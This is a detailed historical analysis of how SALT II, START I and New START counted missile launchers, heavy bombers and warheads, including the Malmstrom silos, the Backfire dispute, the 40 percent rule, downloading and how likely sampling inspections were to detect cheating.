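The last row was Kissinger's worst case. He expected Moscow to use every American rule against the United States, and told the council, "They will start counting a thousand Minutemen." He thought it would eventually settle for 550, but only in return for a concession elsewhere in the agreement. He called the SS-18 problem identical. In both cases, one side had mixed different types of missiles and the other could not tell them apart.

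One of several solutions the council discussed was to set the 50 silos apart as a separate complex. Kissinger's talking points described the squadron as geographically separable, and General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested moving the MIRV support building to the silos to mark them. Duckett had said the CIA often recognised Soviet MIRV deployments by their support bases. Schlesinger thought the move would achieve nothing, since a suspicious Soviet analyst would still count 200.

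Moving the missiles to a field of 150 silos would have reduced the overcount from 150 to 100. Brown put the cost at half a billion dollars, because the Air Force had already spent heavily on preparing Malmstrom.

William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, was willing to let Soviet inspectors visit. "That's certainly a change!" Ford said. Brown thought the Air Force could let them confirm which missiles were MIRVed, but he worried about the electronics they might see on the way and wanted to restrict their movements. Kissinger and Alexis Johnson, who led the delegation in Geneva, were sure Moscow would refuse. Iklé still saw a use for the offer, because it might make the Soviet side stop pressing the issue.

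Waiting was the cheapest option. The Air Force had removed three Minuteman IIs and brought in two Minuteman IIIs before pausing the work. Brown estimated that a delay would cost about $150,000 for the first month and $6,000 for each of the next two, and added, "It's so inexpensive I don't believe it." His doubt was probably justified, since Kissinger's briefing paper gave a Defense Department estimate of $3 million for four or five months. Either figure was small compared with half a billion dollars. Schlesinger still wanted to go ahead. He argued that if Washington stopped and Moscow then agreed to count by complex, the United States would have to choose between an expensive move and an embarrassing request for an exception. Ford preferred to wait at least six weeks.

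Moscow soon eased the problem unprompted. On March 5, Kissinger told the National Security Council that the Soviet delegation had submitted a draft treaty and considered existing national technical means adequate to verify the MIRV limits. He rejected this as an answer to American doubts about Soviet silos, but noted that it had "one advantage" because it suggested that Moscow would not make an issue of the difference between Minuteman II and Minuteman III. Having said that satellites could distinguish MIRVed launchers from others, the Soviets could not easily complain that they were unable to do so.

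According to the base's history, the 50 missiles were operational in April 1975, before the June date Brown had given for finishing the work, so any pause must have been short. For years afterwards, Malmstrom was the only base to operate both types.

The treaty's article on definitions does not mention Malmstrom or define what makes two launchers the same type. Read literally, it might have counted all 1,000 Minuteman silos as launchers of MIRVed ICBMs and put the United States over the ceiling of 820 on the first day, but neither government can have understood it that way.

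### How a launcher stopped counting

During the January discussion, Clements suggested installing the Malmstrom missiles and removing them later if they caused trouble. Ford reminded him that this conflicted with one of their own proposed rules. In Scowcroft's summary, a launcher once counted as MIRVed would always count unless its owner dismantled it, destroyed it, or converted it "under mutually agreed procedures". Without such a rule, a country could announce that it had taken a MIRVed missile out of a silo, and the other side would be unable to tell whether it had put the missile back.

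Officials had not worked out what a convincing conversion would look like. Kissinger's talking points described a case in which the Soviet Union gave up some MIRVed ICBMs in the 1980s to make room for MIRVed submarine missiles. According to the talking points, the panel did not yet see a way to do this without dismantling or destroying the silos. Schlesinger disliked this because the United States might want to make the same trade and keep its empty silos for something else, so he asked the delegation to stress agreed procedures and play down destruction. Kissinger agreed but suspected that Moscow would reject whatever procedure they devised.

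SALT II kept the principle. Under Article VI, weapons counted until their owner dismantled or destroyed them, or removed them under procedures that the Standing Consultative Commission had yet to agree on. The 50 silos at Malmstrom outlasted the treaty by decades before the Air Force demolished them. Malmstrom Air Force Base's *Demolition of final 'Deuce' squadron missile launcher is a New START milestone* describes the demolition of the last one.

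### Counting submarines by class

For submarines, the proposed counting unit was the whole class, which was much larger than a silo. If any submarine in a class carried MIRVed missiles, every missile tube in the class would count. American analysts expected the Soviet Union to develop a MIRVed missile that would fit the tubes of its existing D-class submarines. Once the first submarine with the new missile went to sea, satellites could not show which others had received it. The rule would have added all 420 D-class tubes to the Soviet total at once.

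Kissinger proposed to soften this by counting only 200 tubes a year. Clements pointed out that a phase-in helped only with the pace of production. It did not help a country that never meant to put MIRVs on the whole class. Kissinger thought the Soviet Union was such a country, because Brezhnev had told him that its submarine missiles were not very good. Kissinger wondered about counting only a new, stretched version of the D-class but did not know how anyone would tell it from the original.

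Brown objected that the rule would also apply to American submarines. He believed that the old Polaris boats had the same tubes as the Poseidon boats, so single-warhead Polaris missiles would count as MIRVed until the Navy retired them in the early 1980s. Schlesinger replied that the Polaris missile was completely different and used a smaller tube, which Soviet analysts could recognise. Johnson doubted that they could. Kissinger was not worried, because no MIRVed missile fitted the smaller tube.

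Schlesinger expected Moscow to refuse the class rule. The rule was still unsettled in July 1975, when Kissinger (1975), in *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, recommended leaving it to the delegations in Geneva. The treaty's definitions apply the launcher type rule to both silos and submarine tubes, and do not count by submarine class.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The same July papers report that the Soviet Union had made "a major move" by agreeing to count missiles tested with both single and multiple warheads as MIRVed. But this was an understanding between leaders, and it covered missiles. Papers attached to the *SALT Two Joint Draft Text* (1975) still listed MIRV verification as unresolved in November. The Soviet delegation accepted the American position on launchers in September 1976 but left out two missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

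The two fields had 180 launchers, all of a type that American analysts associated with the SS-19. According to Iklé's memorandum, some held SS-19s and others SS-11s, with "no hard evidence on the mix". The Soviet delegation said that more of them held non-MIRVed missiles than MIRVed ones. If so, counting all 180 as MIRVed would overcount by at least 91, or 11 percent of the 820 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs that the treaty later allowed. The United States had only Moscow's word for this, and Moscow had an obvious interest in claiming a high number of non-MIRVed missiles. Iklé was still relieved, because the statement meant that SS-11s in SS-19 launchers were a problem at two fields and not across the whole Soviet force.

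The exception lasted another year. On September 22, 1977, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, offered Secretary of State Cyrus Vance a limit of 820 MIRVed ICBMs if the United States accepted limits on its air-launched cruise missiles. The next day Carter told Gromyko that the 820 would have to include the launchers at the two fields. According to the Soviet minutes, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Carter conceded in the same presentation that he would leave aside the question of the Soviet Union's modern heavy missiles, which could stay at 308.

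Gromyko returned to the White House on September 27 with Moscow's answer, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. He called the issue "artificially contrived". He said MIRVed launchers had distinctive features that American satellites could see, but he did not say what they were. In early 1975, the United States had invited the Soviet side to name such features. Gromyko then agreed to count all the launchers at both fields within the 820, stressing the word "all", and described the decision as painful.

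In return, he said, Moscow was relying on Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles. The Soviet Union could therefore put them on all 308. This was worth much more than the places it lost in Ukraine, but Moscow probably did not see it as something given in exchange. Carter had made the offer four days earlier, and Gromyko had replied that Vladivostok had already settled the matter in the Soviet Union's favour. Gromyko also asked for a ceiling of 1,250 on MIRVed missiles of all kinds, but Carter wanted 1,200, which became the treaty limit.

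Gromyko and Carter had also argued about the missile type rule, which Gromyko listed among the "big concessions" his government had made. Carter replied that it was not a one-sided concession, because without it someone would have to check every missile. He was right that the rule spared both sides inspections, but it mainly hurt the side that had single-warhead and multiple-warhead versions of the same missile, because its single-warhead missiles used up places under the limit on multiple-warhead missiles.

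The Fourth Common Understanding to Article II(5) of the treaty includes "all ICBM launchers in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas" in the MIRV totals. Naming the areas avoided a possible dispute under the general rule. Gromyko maintained that the MIRVed launchers looked different from the others. If so, they could be two types, and only one would count under that rule. The clause included both without settling whether he was right. It also left Moscow free to replace the remaining SS-11s with SS-19s without adding to its MIRV total, and the count would then be accurate.

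The Fifth Common Understanding was meant to prevent the problem in later construction. If either side built or converted launchers after the treaty entered into force, or significantly changed their visible structure, the external design had to distinguish MIRVed launchers from non-MIRVed ones. Submarines with MIRVed missiles likewise had to look different from those without. Programmes already under way at signature were exempt, so neither side had to alter silos it was then rebuilding. Because the treaty also banned additional fixed ICBM launchers, the rule mattered on land mainly for conversions.

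### Who paid for the ambiguity

Malmstrom and the two Ukrainian fields looked much the same in satellite images, with silos of one kind that held two kinds of missile. The Soviet Union counted all 180 of its launchers there as MIRVed. The United States expected to have to count all 200 at Malmstrom, or even every Minuteman silo, but there is no evidence in the record that it counted more than the 50 at Malmstrom that it had filled with Minuteman IIIs.

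American openness is part of the explanation, because Moscow had fewer doubts about an unmarked Minuteman silo than Washington had about an unmarked Soviet one. Soviet secrecy therefore left the Soviet Union with fewer places under the ceiling. Moscow also gave up its best argument by insisting from 1975 that satellites were sufficient. That made it awkward to demand that the United States count Minuteman II silos as MIRVed, and Moscow still had to give way on its own fields two years later. Kissinger had assumed that the Soviet negotiators would use every American rule against the United States, but he had also remarked at the January meeting that, so far, they had not used verification to put pressure on the United States at all.

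## SALT II: which aircraft count as heavy bombers

Bombers were easy to find by satellite but harder to classify. The same airframe can serve as a bomber, a tanker or a submarine hunter, and a photograph of a parked aircraft may not show which. SALT II's negotiators had to decide which aircraft counted toward the overall ceiling on missile launchers and bombers, which was 2,400 at first and 2,250 from 1981, and which bombers also counted toward the limit of 1,320 MIRVed systems.

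### The definition

Article II(3) of SALT II, as reproduced by FAS, counted every B-52 and B-1 as an American heavy bomber and every Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev (which Americans called the Bear and the Bison) as a Soviet one. Any future type would count if it could carry out a heavy bomber's mission "in a manner similar or superior" to those four. Any type of bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres also counted, whatever the aircraft's own range. A parallel clause covered ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, which neither side had deployed.

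The two governments could dispute little in the list but much in the clause on future types, because they still had to agree on that clause's criteria in the Standing Consultative Commission, where neither could outvote the other.

The treaty applied the logic of the missile type rule to cruise missiles. If one missile flew more than 600 kilometres, every missile of its type counted as long-range. A shorter-range missile was exempt only if it looked different from the outside. The rule covered both nuclear and conventional missiles, although Carter had at first wanted to exclude conventionally armed ones. Croker recounts in *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* that Carter changed his mind after November 1978. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had asked what would happen if the Soviet Union put cruise missiles on an uncounted bomber and called them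 conventional. The United States would have had little confidence that the claim was true.

The treaty also dealt with transport aircraft, which could have made good missile carriers. It defined a "bomber" as an aeroplane of a type originally built to carry bombs or missiles, and Article VIII forbade either side to convert other aircraft to carry long-range cruise missiles. Each side could keep up to 16 aircraft for testing such missiles, and these did not count towards the overall ceiling.

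### Tankers and submarine hunters

Because every aircraft of a listed type counted, the rule would have included tankers that shared a bomber's airframe. The treaty exempted an aircraft if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible features showing that it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these differences by national technical means, though the owner could make them easier to see. Removing the bomb bay might qualify, but repainting the aircraft would not, because it could still drop bombs.

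The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev aircraft that it used as tankers. It promised to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force, but the treaty never entered into force. According to data exchanged at the signing (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists, 1979), the Soviet Union had 2,504 weapons that counted toward the overall ceiling, including 156 heavy bombers. It would have had to scrap 254 weapons to reach the limit of 2,250. Without the exemption for the tankers, it would have had to scrap 285.

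The negotiators handled the Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter derived from the Tupolev-95, differently. They agreed that in its current configuration it was a separate type, so the Soviet Union did not have to alter it and could go on improving it as an anti-submarine aircraft. In the same statement, they agreed that this set no precedent for later aircraft, which suggests that they saw it as a bargain over one awkward case. The exemption would not have covered a Tupolev-142 refitted as a bomber, but American intelligence would have had to notice the refit.

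### Marking the B-52s

Cruise missiles raised a different problem for the United States, which planned to put them on some of its B-52s and leave others with bombs. In June 1979 it declared 573 heavy bombers, three of them equipped for long-range cruise missiles, and 1,046 launchers of MIRVed missiles. If those three aircraft had made the whole bomber force count toward the ceiling of 1,320, the American total would have been 1,619.

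The treaty therefore set a weaker standard for the four listed types. A B-52 without cruise missiles did not count toward the 1,320 limit if it had "externally observable differences" from a B-52 with them. The differences did not have to show that the aircraft could not carry the missiles. Any other type of bomber had to meet the functional standard. The concession was limited because a B-52 excluded from the 1,320 limit still counted toward the overall ceiling.

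According to AirVectors, an aviation history site, the Air Force added small extensions called "strakelets" where the front of the wing meets the fuselage on B-52Gs equipped for cruise missiles, so that these bombers could be recognised under SALT II. The strakelets were not needed to launch missiles, so a country that wanted to cheat could have left them off. The other side would then have had to spot the missiles themselves, which was feasible for the 12 that a B-52G carried on pylons under its wings but much harder for missiles in a bomb bay, where the later B-52H could carry eight.

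Removing a bomber from the count was harder than keeping it out. A bomber began to count toward the 1,320 limit when it left the shop that had converted it to carry cruise missiles. To remove it, the owner had to follow procedures based on functionally related differences, which meant making a visible change that showed the bomber could no longer carry cruise missiles. A B-52 that had never carried them only had to look different from one that did.

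### One place for 20 missiles

A bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles counted once toward the limit of 1,320, however many missiles it carried. The comparison below uses 100 of each weapon, with loads the treaty allowed.

| Force | Cruise missiles or warheads | Places in the 1,320 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 B-52s with 20 cruise missiles each | 2,000 | 100 |
| 100 SS-18s with ten warheads each | 1,000 | 100 |
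| 100 Minuteman IIIs with three warheads each | 300 | 100 |
| 100 B-52s with bombs and short-range missiles | No limit on the load | 0 |

No bomber of the four listed types could be equipped for more than 20 cruise missiles, and a side's whole fleet of cruise-missile bombers could not average more than 28 per aircraft. For the average, each aircraft counted as carrying the most missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped for, so loading fewer missiles on an aircraft did not lower the average.

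The gap between the 20 missiles on a B-52 and the permitted average of 28 left room for a much larger carrier. Suppose the United States had 100 B-52s with 20 missiles each and 20 aircraft of a new type. The average would allow 120 × 28 = 3,360 missiles. The B-52s would use 2,000, leaving 1,360 for the new aircraft, or 68 each, though each would still count as one heavy bomber.

Neither limit on missiles was tight in practice. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *Air-Launched Cruise Missile (AGM-86)* gives a total production of 1,715 nuclear-armed missiles by October 1986. That is about 13 for each of the 131 B-52s equipped to carry them a month later.

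The limit on bombers mattered more. During the Ford administration, a newspaper columnist whose piece is in the CIA's *Reckless Concession* file attacked the American offer to count cruise-missile bombers at all. The columnist argued that 1,286 MIRVed missiles, deployed or planned, would leave only 34 places under the combined ceiling of 1,320, which would probably end the cruise-missile programme. The arithmetic was right, but the columnist was too pessimistic about how many MIRVed missiles the United States would have. It eventually fitted 130 cruise-missile bombers under the ceiling, which implies that it had at most 1,190 launchers of MIRVed missiles by then.

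According to FAS, Reagan announced in May 1986 that SALT's ceilings would no longer govern American decisions. In November a newly converted B-52G, the 131st converted B-52 and the one that put the United States over the SALT II limit, flew from San Antonio to Carswell Air Force Base, also in Texas. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* dated the breach from the aircraft's landing, but under the treaty's rule it counted as soon as it left the conversion shop.

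### How far could Backfire fly?

Backfire was NATO's name for the Tupolev-22M, a swing-wing bomber that an American satellite photographed at a factory in Kazan in August 1969. The Soviet Union assigned it to attacks on Europe and on ships. The dispute over whether it could also attack the United States became one of the longest of SALT II.

The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes how analysts estimated the bomber's range. They measured the aircraft in satellite photographs, worked out how much of its volume could hold fuel, and assumed an engine efficiency and a flight profile. The Air Force estimated 5,400 nautical miles, while the CIA and the State Department estimated between 3,525 and 4,150. An intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in 1976 wrote that the answers depended largely on "the assumptions with which one starts".

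After the Cold War the true figure turned out to be about 3,700 nautical miles, near the bottom of the CIA's range of estimates. In the late 1970s the aviation writer Bill Sweetman had used a grainy magazine photograph and a drawing device to estimate that Backfire carried 50 tonnes of fuel. A Tupolev fact sheet later gave 54.

A better range estimate would still not have settled the classification. The 5,500-kilometre threshold for intercontinental missiles was little help because bombers, unlike missiles, usually return. Halving each range gives a rough limit on how far a bomber could fly out and return without refuelling.

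| Source of estimate | One-way range | Return flight |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 10,000 km | 5,000 km |
| CIA and State Department, high | 7,700 km | 3,850 km |
| CIA and State Department, low | 6,500 km | 3,250 km |
| Figure known after the Cold War | 6,800 km | 3,400 km |

By every estimate, the Backfire could fly more than 5,500 kilometres one way, but could not reach a target that far away and return. It was therefore intercontinental only if its crew would fly on and land in a third country, as some American studies assumed, rather than return home. Refuelling in the air would extend both distances. Early Backfires had the probes for it, but the Soviet Union had few tankers and was not building more.

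The argument was therefore about how the Soviet Union would use the aircraft. The National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976 reported that Backfire was well suited to attacking targets around the edges of Europe and Asia. Most agencies thought it unlikely to be given intercontinental missions, but the Air Force expected that some of the bombers would be. The Defense Intelligence Agency argued that a capability Moscow could use whenever it chose was a threat in itself, a claim that satellite photographs could not refute.

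### Why the United States left Backfire out

After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that neither Backfire nor the American FB-111, a smaller swing-wing bomber, was a heavy bomber. Senator Henry Jackson objected, and in March 1975 the American delegation proposed a draft treaty that counted Backfire as one. According to Croker, an Air Force colonel who studied the dispute at a State Department seminar, Schlesinger had told Alexis Johnson, the head of the delegation, to try this but did not expect it to succeed.

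A paper for Ford's National Security Council, now at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, proposed that the United States could accept assurances about how the Soviet Union would use Backfire, limit it separately from the 2,400 total, or leave it unlimited in exchange for American cruise missiles. Kissinger took two offers to Moscow in January 1976. The first would have exempted the 120 Backfires already built and counted all later ones. The second would have allowed 275 until 1982, with no limit afterwards. Neither produced an agreement. Brezhnev had personally assured Ford the previous summer that Backfire could not be used against the United States, and he saw the matter as a question of honour.

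Moscow also had a practical reason to refuse to count Backfire. It already faced cuts to reach the 2,250 limit, and it would have had to give up one more missile launcher or bomber for each Backfire counted. If Washington had insisted, Moscow would have revived its demand to count American aircraft based in Europe. Defence Secretary Harold Brown cared much more about protecting the cruise missile than about counting Backfire, which his SALT staff called either the world's best medium bomber or the worst heavy one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff kept recommending that Backfire count, but by 1977 they were the only agency taking a hard line.

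The American decision looks sound in retrospect. The Soviet Union did not deploy Backfire as a strategic bomber, and trading away aircraft in Europe to count it would have been a major concession. Article II(3) of the treaty still applied to Backfire. If the Soviet Union had equipped it for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres, the type would have become a heavy bomber under the treaty, whatever the aircraft's own range.

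### Brezhnev's assurances

The United States accepted a Soviet promise about the Backfire bomber instead of a counting rule. On June 16, 1979, Brezhnev handed Carter a written statement that Backfire was a medium bomber and that the Soviet Union did not intend to make it capable of operating at intercontinental distances. The Soviet Union also promised not to increase the bomber's "radius of action" enough to reach American territory, not to give it that reach by refuelling it in flight, and not to raise its rate of production.

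The statement did not give the rate. When Carter asked Gromyko to confirm that it was 30 a year, Gromyko refused to answer, and the argument continued the next day. Brezhnev then confirmed the figure, adding, "another Soviet concession!" Carter replied that the United States regarded the commitments as essential to the treaty and that any significant improvement in range or payload would be inconsistent with them. The Soviet side answered that American interpretations did not bind it.

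Senators found the statement easy to attack. It promised not to give Backfire a capability the aircraft already had on one-way flights, and it ruled out refuelling for an aircraft designed with a refuelling probe. The promise was more defensible than critics allowed, because it referred to radius, which means the distance an aircraft can fly out and still return. That defence did not apply to Alaska, since Backfires had reportedly flown from Anadyr, on the Bering Sea.

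The statement's legal standing was also doubtful. The Senate received an English text signed by Vance but by no Soviet official. In November 1979 the Foreign Relations Committee proposed a reservation that would have required Moscow to agree explicitly that the statement was binding. The committee rejected an amendment to count each Backfire as three-quarters of a strategic weapon and each FB-111 as half of one. Moscow would certainly have refused the amendment, under which 400 Soviet Backfires would have counted as 300 weapons and about 75 American FB-111s as 38.

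A House Armed Services Committee panel made a stronger objection, that limits on peacetime deployment would mean nothing once a war had begun. It warned that 400 Backfires by 1985 could add 25 to 30 percent to the explosive power the Soviet Union could deliver. The panel's logic was hard to answer, but its forecast was too high, since the Soviet Union had about 235 Backfires in 1984. European governments complained that the promise protected only American territory, and Croker quotes the remark that "a bad Backfire kills Americans, a good Backfire kills Europeans".

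The production limit was the easiest promise to check, because satellites could observe the factory at Kazan. Senator Carl Levin, who broadly supported the treaty, wondered whether building 31 or 32 aircraft in a year would justify abandoning it. American photo analysts later estimated production at 30.5 aircraft for the year to July 1983.

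## START I and New START: from attributed to actual missile warheads

SALT II counted a missile with three warheads the same as a missile with ten. START I, which George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited warheads. Each side could have 6,000, with no more than 4,900 on ballistic missiles. Satellite images still could not show how many warheads were under a nose cone, so the negotiators had to assign a warhead count to every type of missile and agree on where those counts would come from.

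The cuts took effect in three steps after the treaty entered into force in December 1994. The text in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty* sets these ceilings for each side:

| Ceiling | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and heavy bombers | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads, total | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Attributed warheads on ballistic missiles | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

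Within the final total, each side could have no more than 1,100 warheads on mobile ICBMs and 1,540 on heavy ICBMs, in practice the SS-18. The combined throw-weight of each side's missiles could not exceed 3,600 tonnes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the warhead sublimits existed partly because the United States wanted to restrict Soviet weapons it considered destabilising.

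### One number for every missile of a type

Each side calculated the other's missile warheads by counting its silos, submarine tubes and mobile launchers, assuming that each held a missile, and multiplying by the number of warheads attributed to that type of missile. Removing a missile from its silo did not lower the count, because under Article III(2) it still counted as being in the silo until another missile replaced it.

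For missiles that already existed in 1991, the attributed warhead numbers came from a Memorandum of Understanding, an annex of data that both governments had agreed on. The Congressional Research Service notes that the number was usually the most the missile had carried in a test. Minuteman III was an exception. It had flown with seven re-entry vehicles, but the treaty attributed three to it, the number it carried in its silos.

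START I's ceilings of 154 heavy ICBMs and 1,540 warheads on them imply ten warheads for each SS-18, the same as SALT II's cap. That figure was open to argument because Soviet tests had reportedly prepared the missile to dispense 14. If all 154 had carried 14, the true total would have been 2,156 warheads, or 616 more than the treaty counted. START I's rule for new missiles might well have attributed 14 warheads to the SS-18, but it was an existing type and kept its agreed number.

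### New missiles and the 40 percent rule

A new type of missile had no agreed number of warheads, so Article III(4) attributed to it the highest number of re-entry vehicles with which it had flown. SALT II had capped the number of release manoeuvres a bus could perform, but START I added the manoeuvres that released nothing to the actual releases. If a missile released three re-entry vehicles in a test and performed five more release manoeuvres with nothing to drop, START I attributed eight warheads to it.

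A state could still keep its warhead count low by testing few warheads on a missile able to carry many. It might test a large new missile with two re-entry vehicles, deploy 100 of these missiles, which would count as 200 warheads, and load them to capacity in a crisis. The extra warheads would be untested on that missile, but if the bus and the re-entry vehicles were already familiar from other missiles, the state might accept the risk.

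The 40 percent rule set a minimum for the number of warheads attributed to a missile, based on what the missile could lift. The calculation divided 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on that type. The minimum was the nearest whole number below the result.

Suppose a new missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kg, and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighs 95 kg. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 400 kg, and 400/95 is 4.2, so the treaty attributes at least four warheads. If the missile has flown with two, it counts as four. If it has flown with six, it counts as six. (Read literally, the rule gives only three for a re-entry vehicle of exactly 100 kg, because the nearest whole number smaller than 4.0 is three.)

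The rule also covered new missiles with a single re-entry vehicle. For a missile with 1,000 kg of throw-weight to count as one warhead, its re-entry vehicle had to weigh at least 200 kg, since anything lighter would push the result above two.

The minimum could be lower than the number of warheads a missile was able to carry. Throw-weight also has to lift the bus, its fuel and any decoys. If these took up half of the 1,000 kg, there would be room for five re-entry vehicles of 95 kg, one more than the minimum. The owner could therefore still hide some capacity, but much less than if the number depended only on what it chose to test.

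The rule depended on throw-weight, which American intelligence had found the hardest thing to measure under SALT II. START I made it easier to measure by replacing SALT II's compromise on encryption with a requirement that both sides broadcast the telemetry from missile tests and, with narrow exceptions, not encrypt it.

The 40 percent rule did not automatically apply to a missile whose front section, the part at the top that holds the re-entry vehicles, had a fundamentally new design. A joint commission had to agree on whether the rule should apply, and until it did, the missile would be counted as carrying the highest number of re-entry vehicles tested on it. Since either side could delay agreement indefinitely, the treaty allowed each side only two such missiles.

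The treaty also had to distinguish new missiles from improved old ones, because only new types were subject to these rules. Under the definitions reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a missile was new if its launch weight or length changed by ten percent, double SALT II's threshold, or if its diameter changed by five percent. It was also new if it had a different number of stages or kind of propellant. An increase in throw-weight made a missile new only if the increase was at least 21 percent and the length of the first stage changed by at least five percent. A country could therefore improve an existing missile a good deal without reopening the question of how many warheads to attribute to it.

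### Taking warheads off

Under attribution by type, a government that kept its missiles but removed some of their warheads would see no reduction in its warhead count. START I therefore allowed downloading, in which a government could remove warheads from a group of missiles and have fewer attributed to them.

Downloading is easy to reverse. Technicians who can take two re-entry vehicles off a missile can also put them back, and satellites cannot detect either operation. A state that had downloaded hundreds of missiles could exceed the ceiling within months without building anything. The treaty therefore limited downloading in several ways, with separate terms for Minuteman III.

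| Condition | Minuteman III | Other existing types |
|---|---|---|
| Most warheads removed in total | 1,250, less those removed from other types | 500 |
| Most removed from each missile | No separate figure | Four |
| Different loadings of one type | Not at the same base | Not at the same ICBM base, or on submarines based on the same ocean |
| Old warhead platform destroyed | Always | If more than two warheads come off |

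Each side could have at most 1,250 warheads downloaded at any one time, and the United States could download only Minuteman III and two other types of missile. The treaty counted four warheads against the Soviet limit for every deployed SS-N-18, a submarine missile that had flown with seven. With 200 of these missiles deployed, the Soviet Union would have used 800 of its 1,250 before it downloaded anything else.

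Separate bases made the rule much easier to check. If a base could hold both three-warhead and one-warhead Minuteman IIIs, an inspector who found three warheads on a missile would have to establish whether that missile was allowed three. With one loading per base, the inspector could check any missile there against the same number.

The same condition could make downloading awkward for submarines. Suppose the United States based eight submarines in the Pacific, each with 24 missiles of one type. Removing two warheads from every missile would remove 384 in total. Removing three would remove 576, more than the 500 allowed, and the Navy could not meet the limit by downloading only some of the submarines.

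The platform is the structure on which the re-entry vehicles sit. Once a government replaced it with one built for fewer warheads, reloading the missile required a stock of the old platforms as well as stored warheads. But a government could remove one or two warheads from missiles other than Minuteman III and keep the old platform. Each side could therefore have 250 missiles with two empty places each, enough for 500 more warheads. The negotiators evidently thought this tolerable compared with the ceiling of 6,000.

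States could download only existing types of missile. If a state downloaded an ICBM other than Minuteman III, it also could not give any new type of ICBM more warheads than the lowest number it had reached by downloading. A similar rule applied to submarine missiles. Without these rules, a state could have downloaded old missiles to make room for a new multiple-warhead missile, then later put warheads back on the old ones.

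### What inspectors checked under START I

Unlike the SALT agreements, START I let inspectors visit missile bases. They could select a deployed missile and look at its front section to confirm that it held no more re-entry vehicles than the treaty attributed to that type of missile. The inspected country could cover the re-entry vehicles so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

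START I inspectors checked that a missile carried no more warheads than the number attributed to its type, and the owner did not have to tell them how many it actually carried. Finding nine warheads on an eight-warhead type was a violation, but a missile found with five still counted as eight. The inspections therefore made it harder to exceed the attributed number but did not change the counting method.

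Mobile missiles required more verification than silo-based ones because satellites can count silos far more reliably than trucks. The United States had at first proposed banning mobile ICBMs, partly because some officials doubted that it could count them, but the Soviet Union refused. The Congressional Research Service explains that each side could instead watch the other's final assembly plant and count the missiles as they came out. The two governments also recorded each mobile missile's serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier, and told each other when the missiles moved between sites. An unlisted serial number would have shown an inspector that a missile was undeclared.

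Spare missiles had been a concern since 1972, and START I limited each side to 250 of them for mobile launchers. SALT II had banned "rapid reload" without defining it. START I defined it as reloading a silo in under 12 hours or a mobile launcher in under four.

### Warheads that existed only on paper

By the 2000s, attribution was using up a noticeable share of the United States' warhead limit under START I. The United States had converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but had left their missile compartments in place, so each submarine still counted as carrying 24 Trident missiles with eight warheads per missile. Although the submarines carried none of these warheads, together they counted for 768 of the 6,000 allowed, or nearly 13 percent.

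The United States also had 100 empty silos. Fifty had held the ten-warhead Peacekeeper until 2005, and the other 50 Minuteman IIIs until 2008. To remove a silo from the count, its owner had to dig it out to a depth of eight metres or blow it up to a depth of six. The Air Force had done neither, so every silo still counted as if its missile were there.

The United States could accept these overcounts under a ceiling of 6,000, but they would have mattered much more under a lower one. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 but avoided the problem by having no counting rule. Because the treaty did not define what it limited, the United States could include bomber weapons stored near the aircraft in its total while Russia left its own out, and neither could object to the other's count.

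### New START counts what is on the missile

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, including empty launchers. Under Article III, the number of warheads counted for a missile was the number of re-entry vehicles "emplaced" on it. The treaty still attributed a set number of warheads to each bomber.

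Suppose a country has ten missiles of a type that can carry eight warheads each, and has put four warheads on six of them and five on the other four. START I would have counted 80 warheads unless the country had formally downloaded the missiles, while New START would have counted the 44 actually on them.

The United States would have found the old method very hard to accept under a ceiling of 1,550 warheads. It planned to keep 240 submarine missile tubes in operation, which at eight warheads each would have counted as 1,920, before adding any land-based missiles or bombers. It would have had to scrap submarines or remove more warheads from its missiles than START I permitted. Counting actual warheads let it spread a smaller number across the missiles it already had.

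The new count started with each side telling the other, every six months, its total number of warheads on deployed missiles. A shared database listed every missile's location and unique identifier, usually the factory serial number. Each side also notified the other when missiles moved, and a missile found at an unlisted site was a violation in itself.

Inspectors then tested these declarations by sampling. Each side could make ten visits a year to the other's bases and examine one missile or three bombers on each visit. The hosts first handed over a list showing how many warheads each missile at the base carried, and the inspectors then picked a missile. The hosts opened it with the re-entry vehicles covered, and the inspectors counted the vehicles and compared the total with the list. Because the hosts had to hand over the list before they knew which missile would be picked, they could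 not adjust its entry to match.

### How much ten inspections can find

Inspectors did not visit every missile, so the declared total was never fully checked. The risk of being caught was meant to deter cheating. If a fraction *f* of a country's missiles carry more warheads than declared, and every missile is equally likely to be inspected, the chance that *n* inspections find at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

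| Share of missiles with extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year (10 inspections) | Chance over five years (50 inspections) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% |

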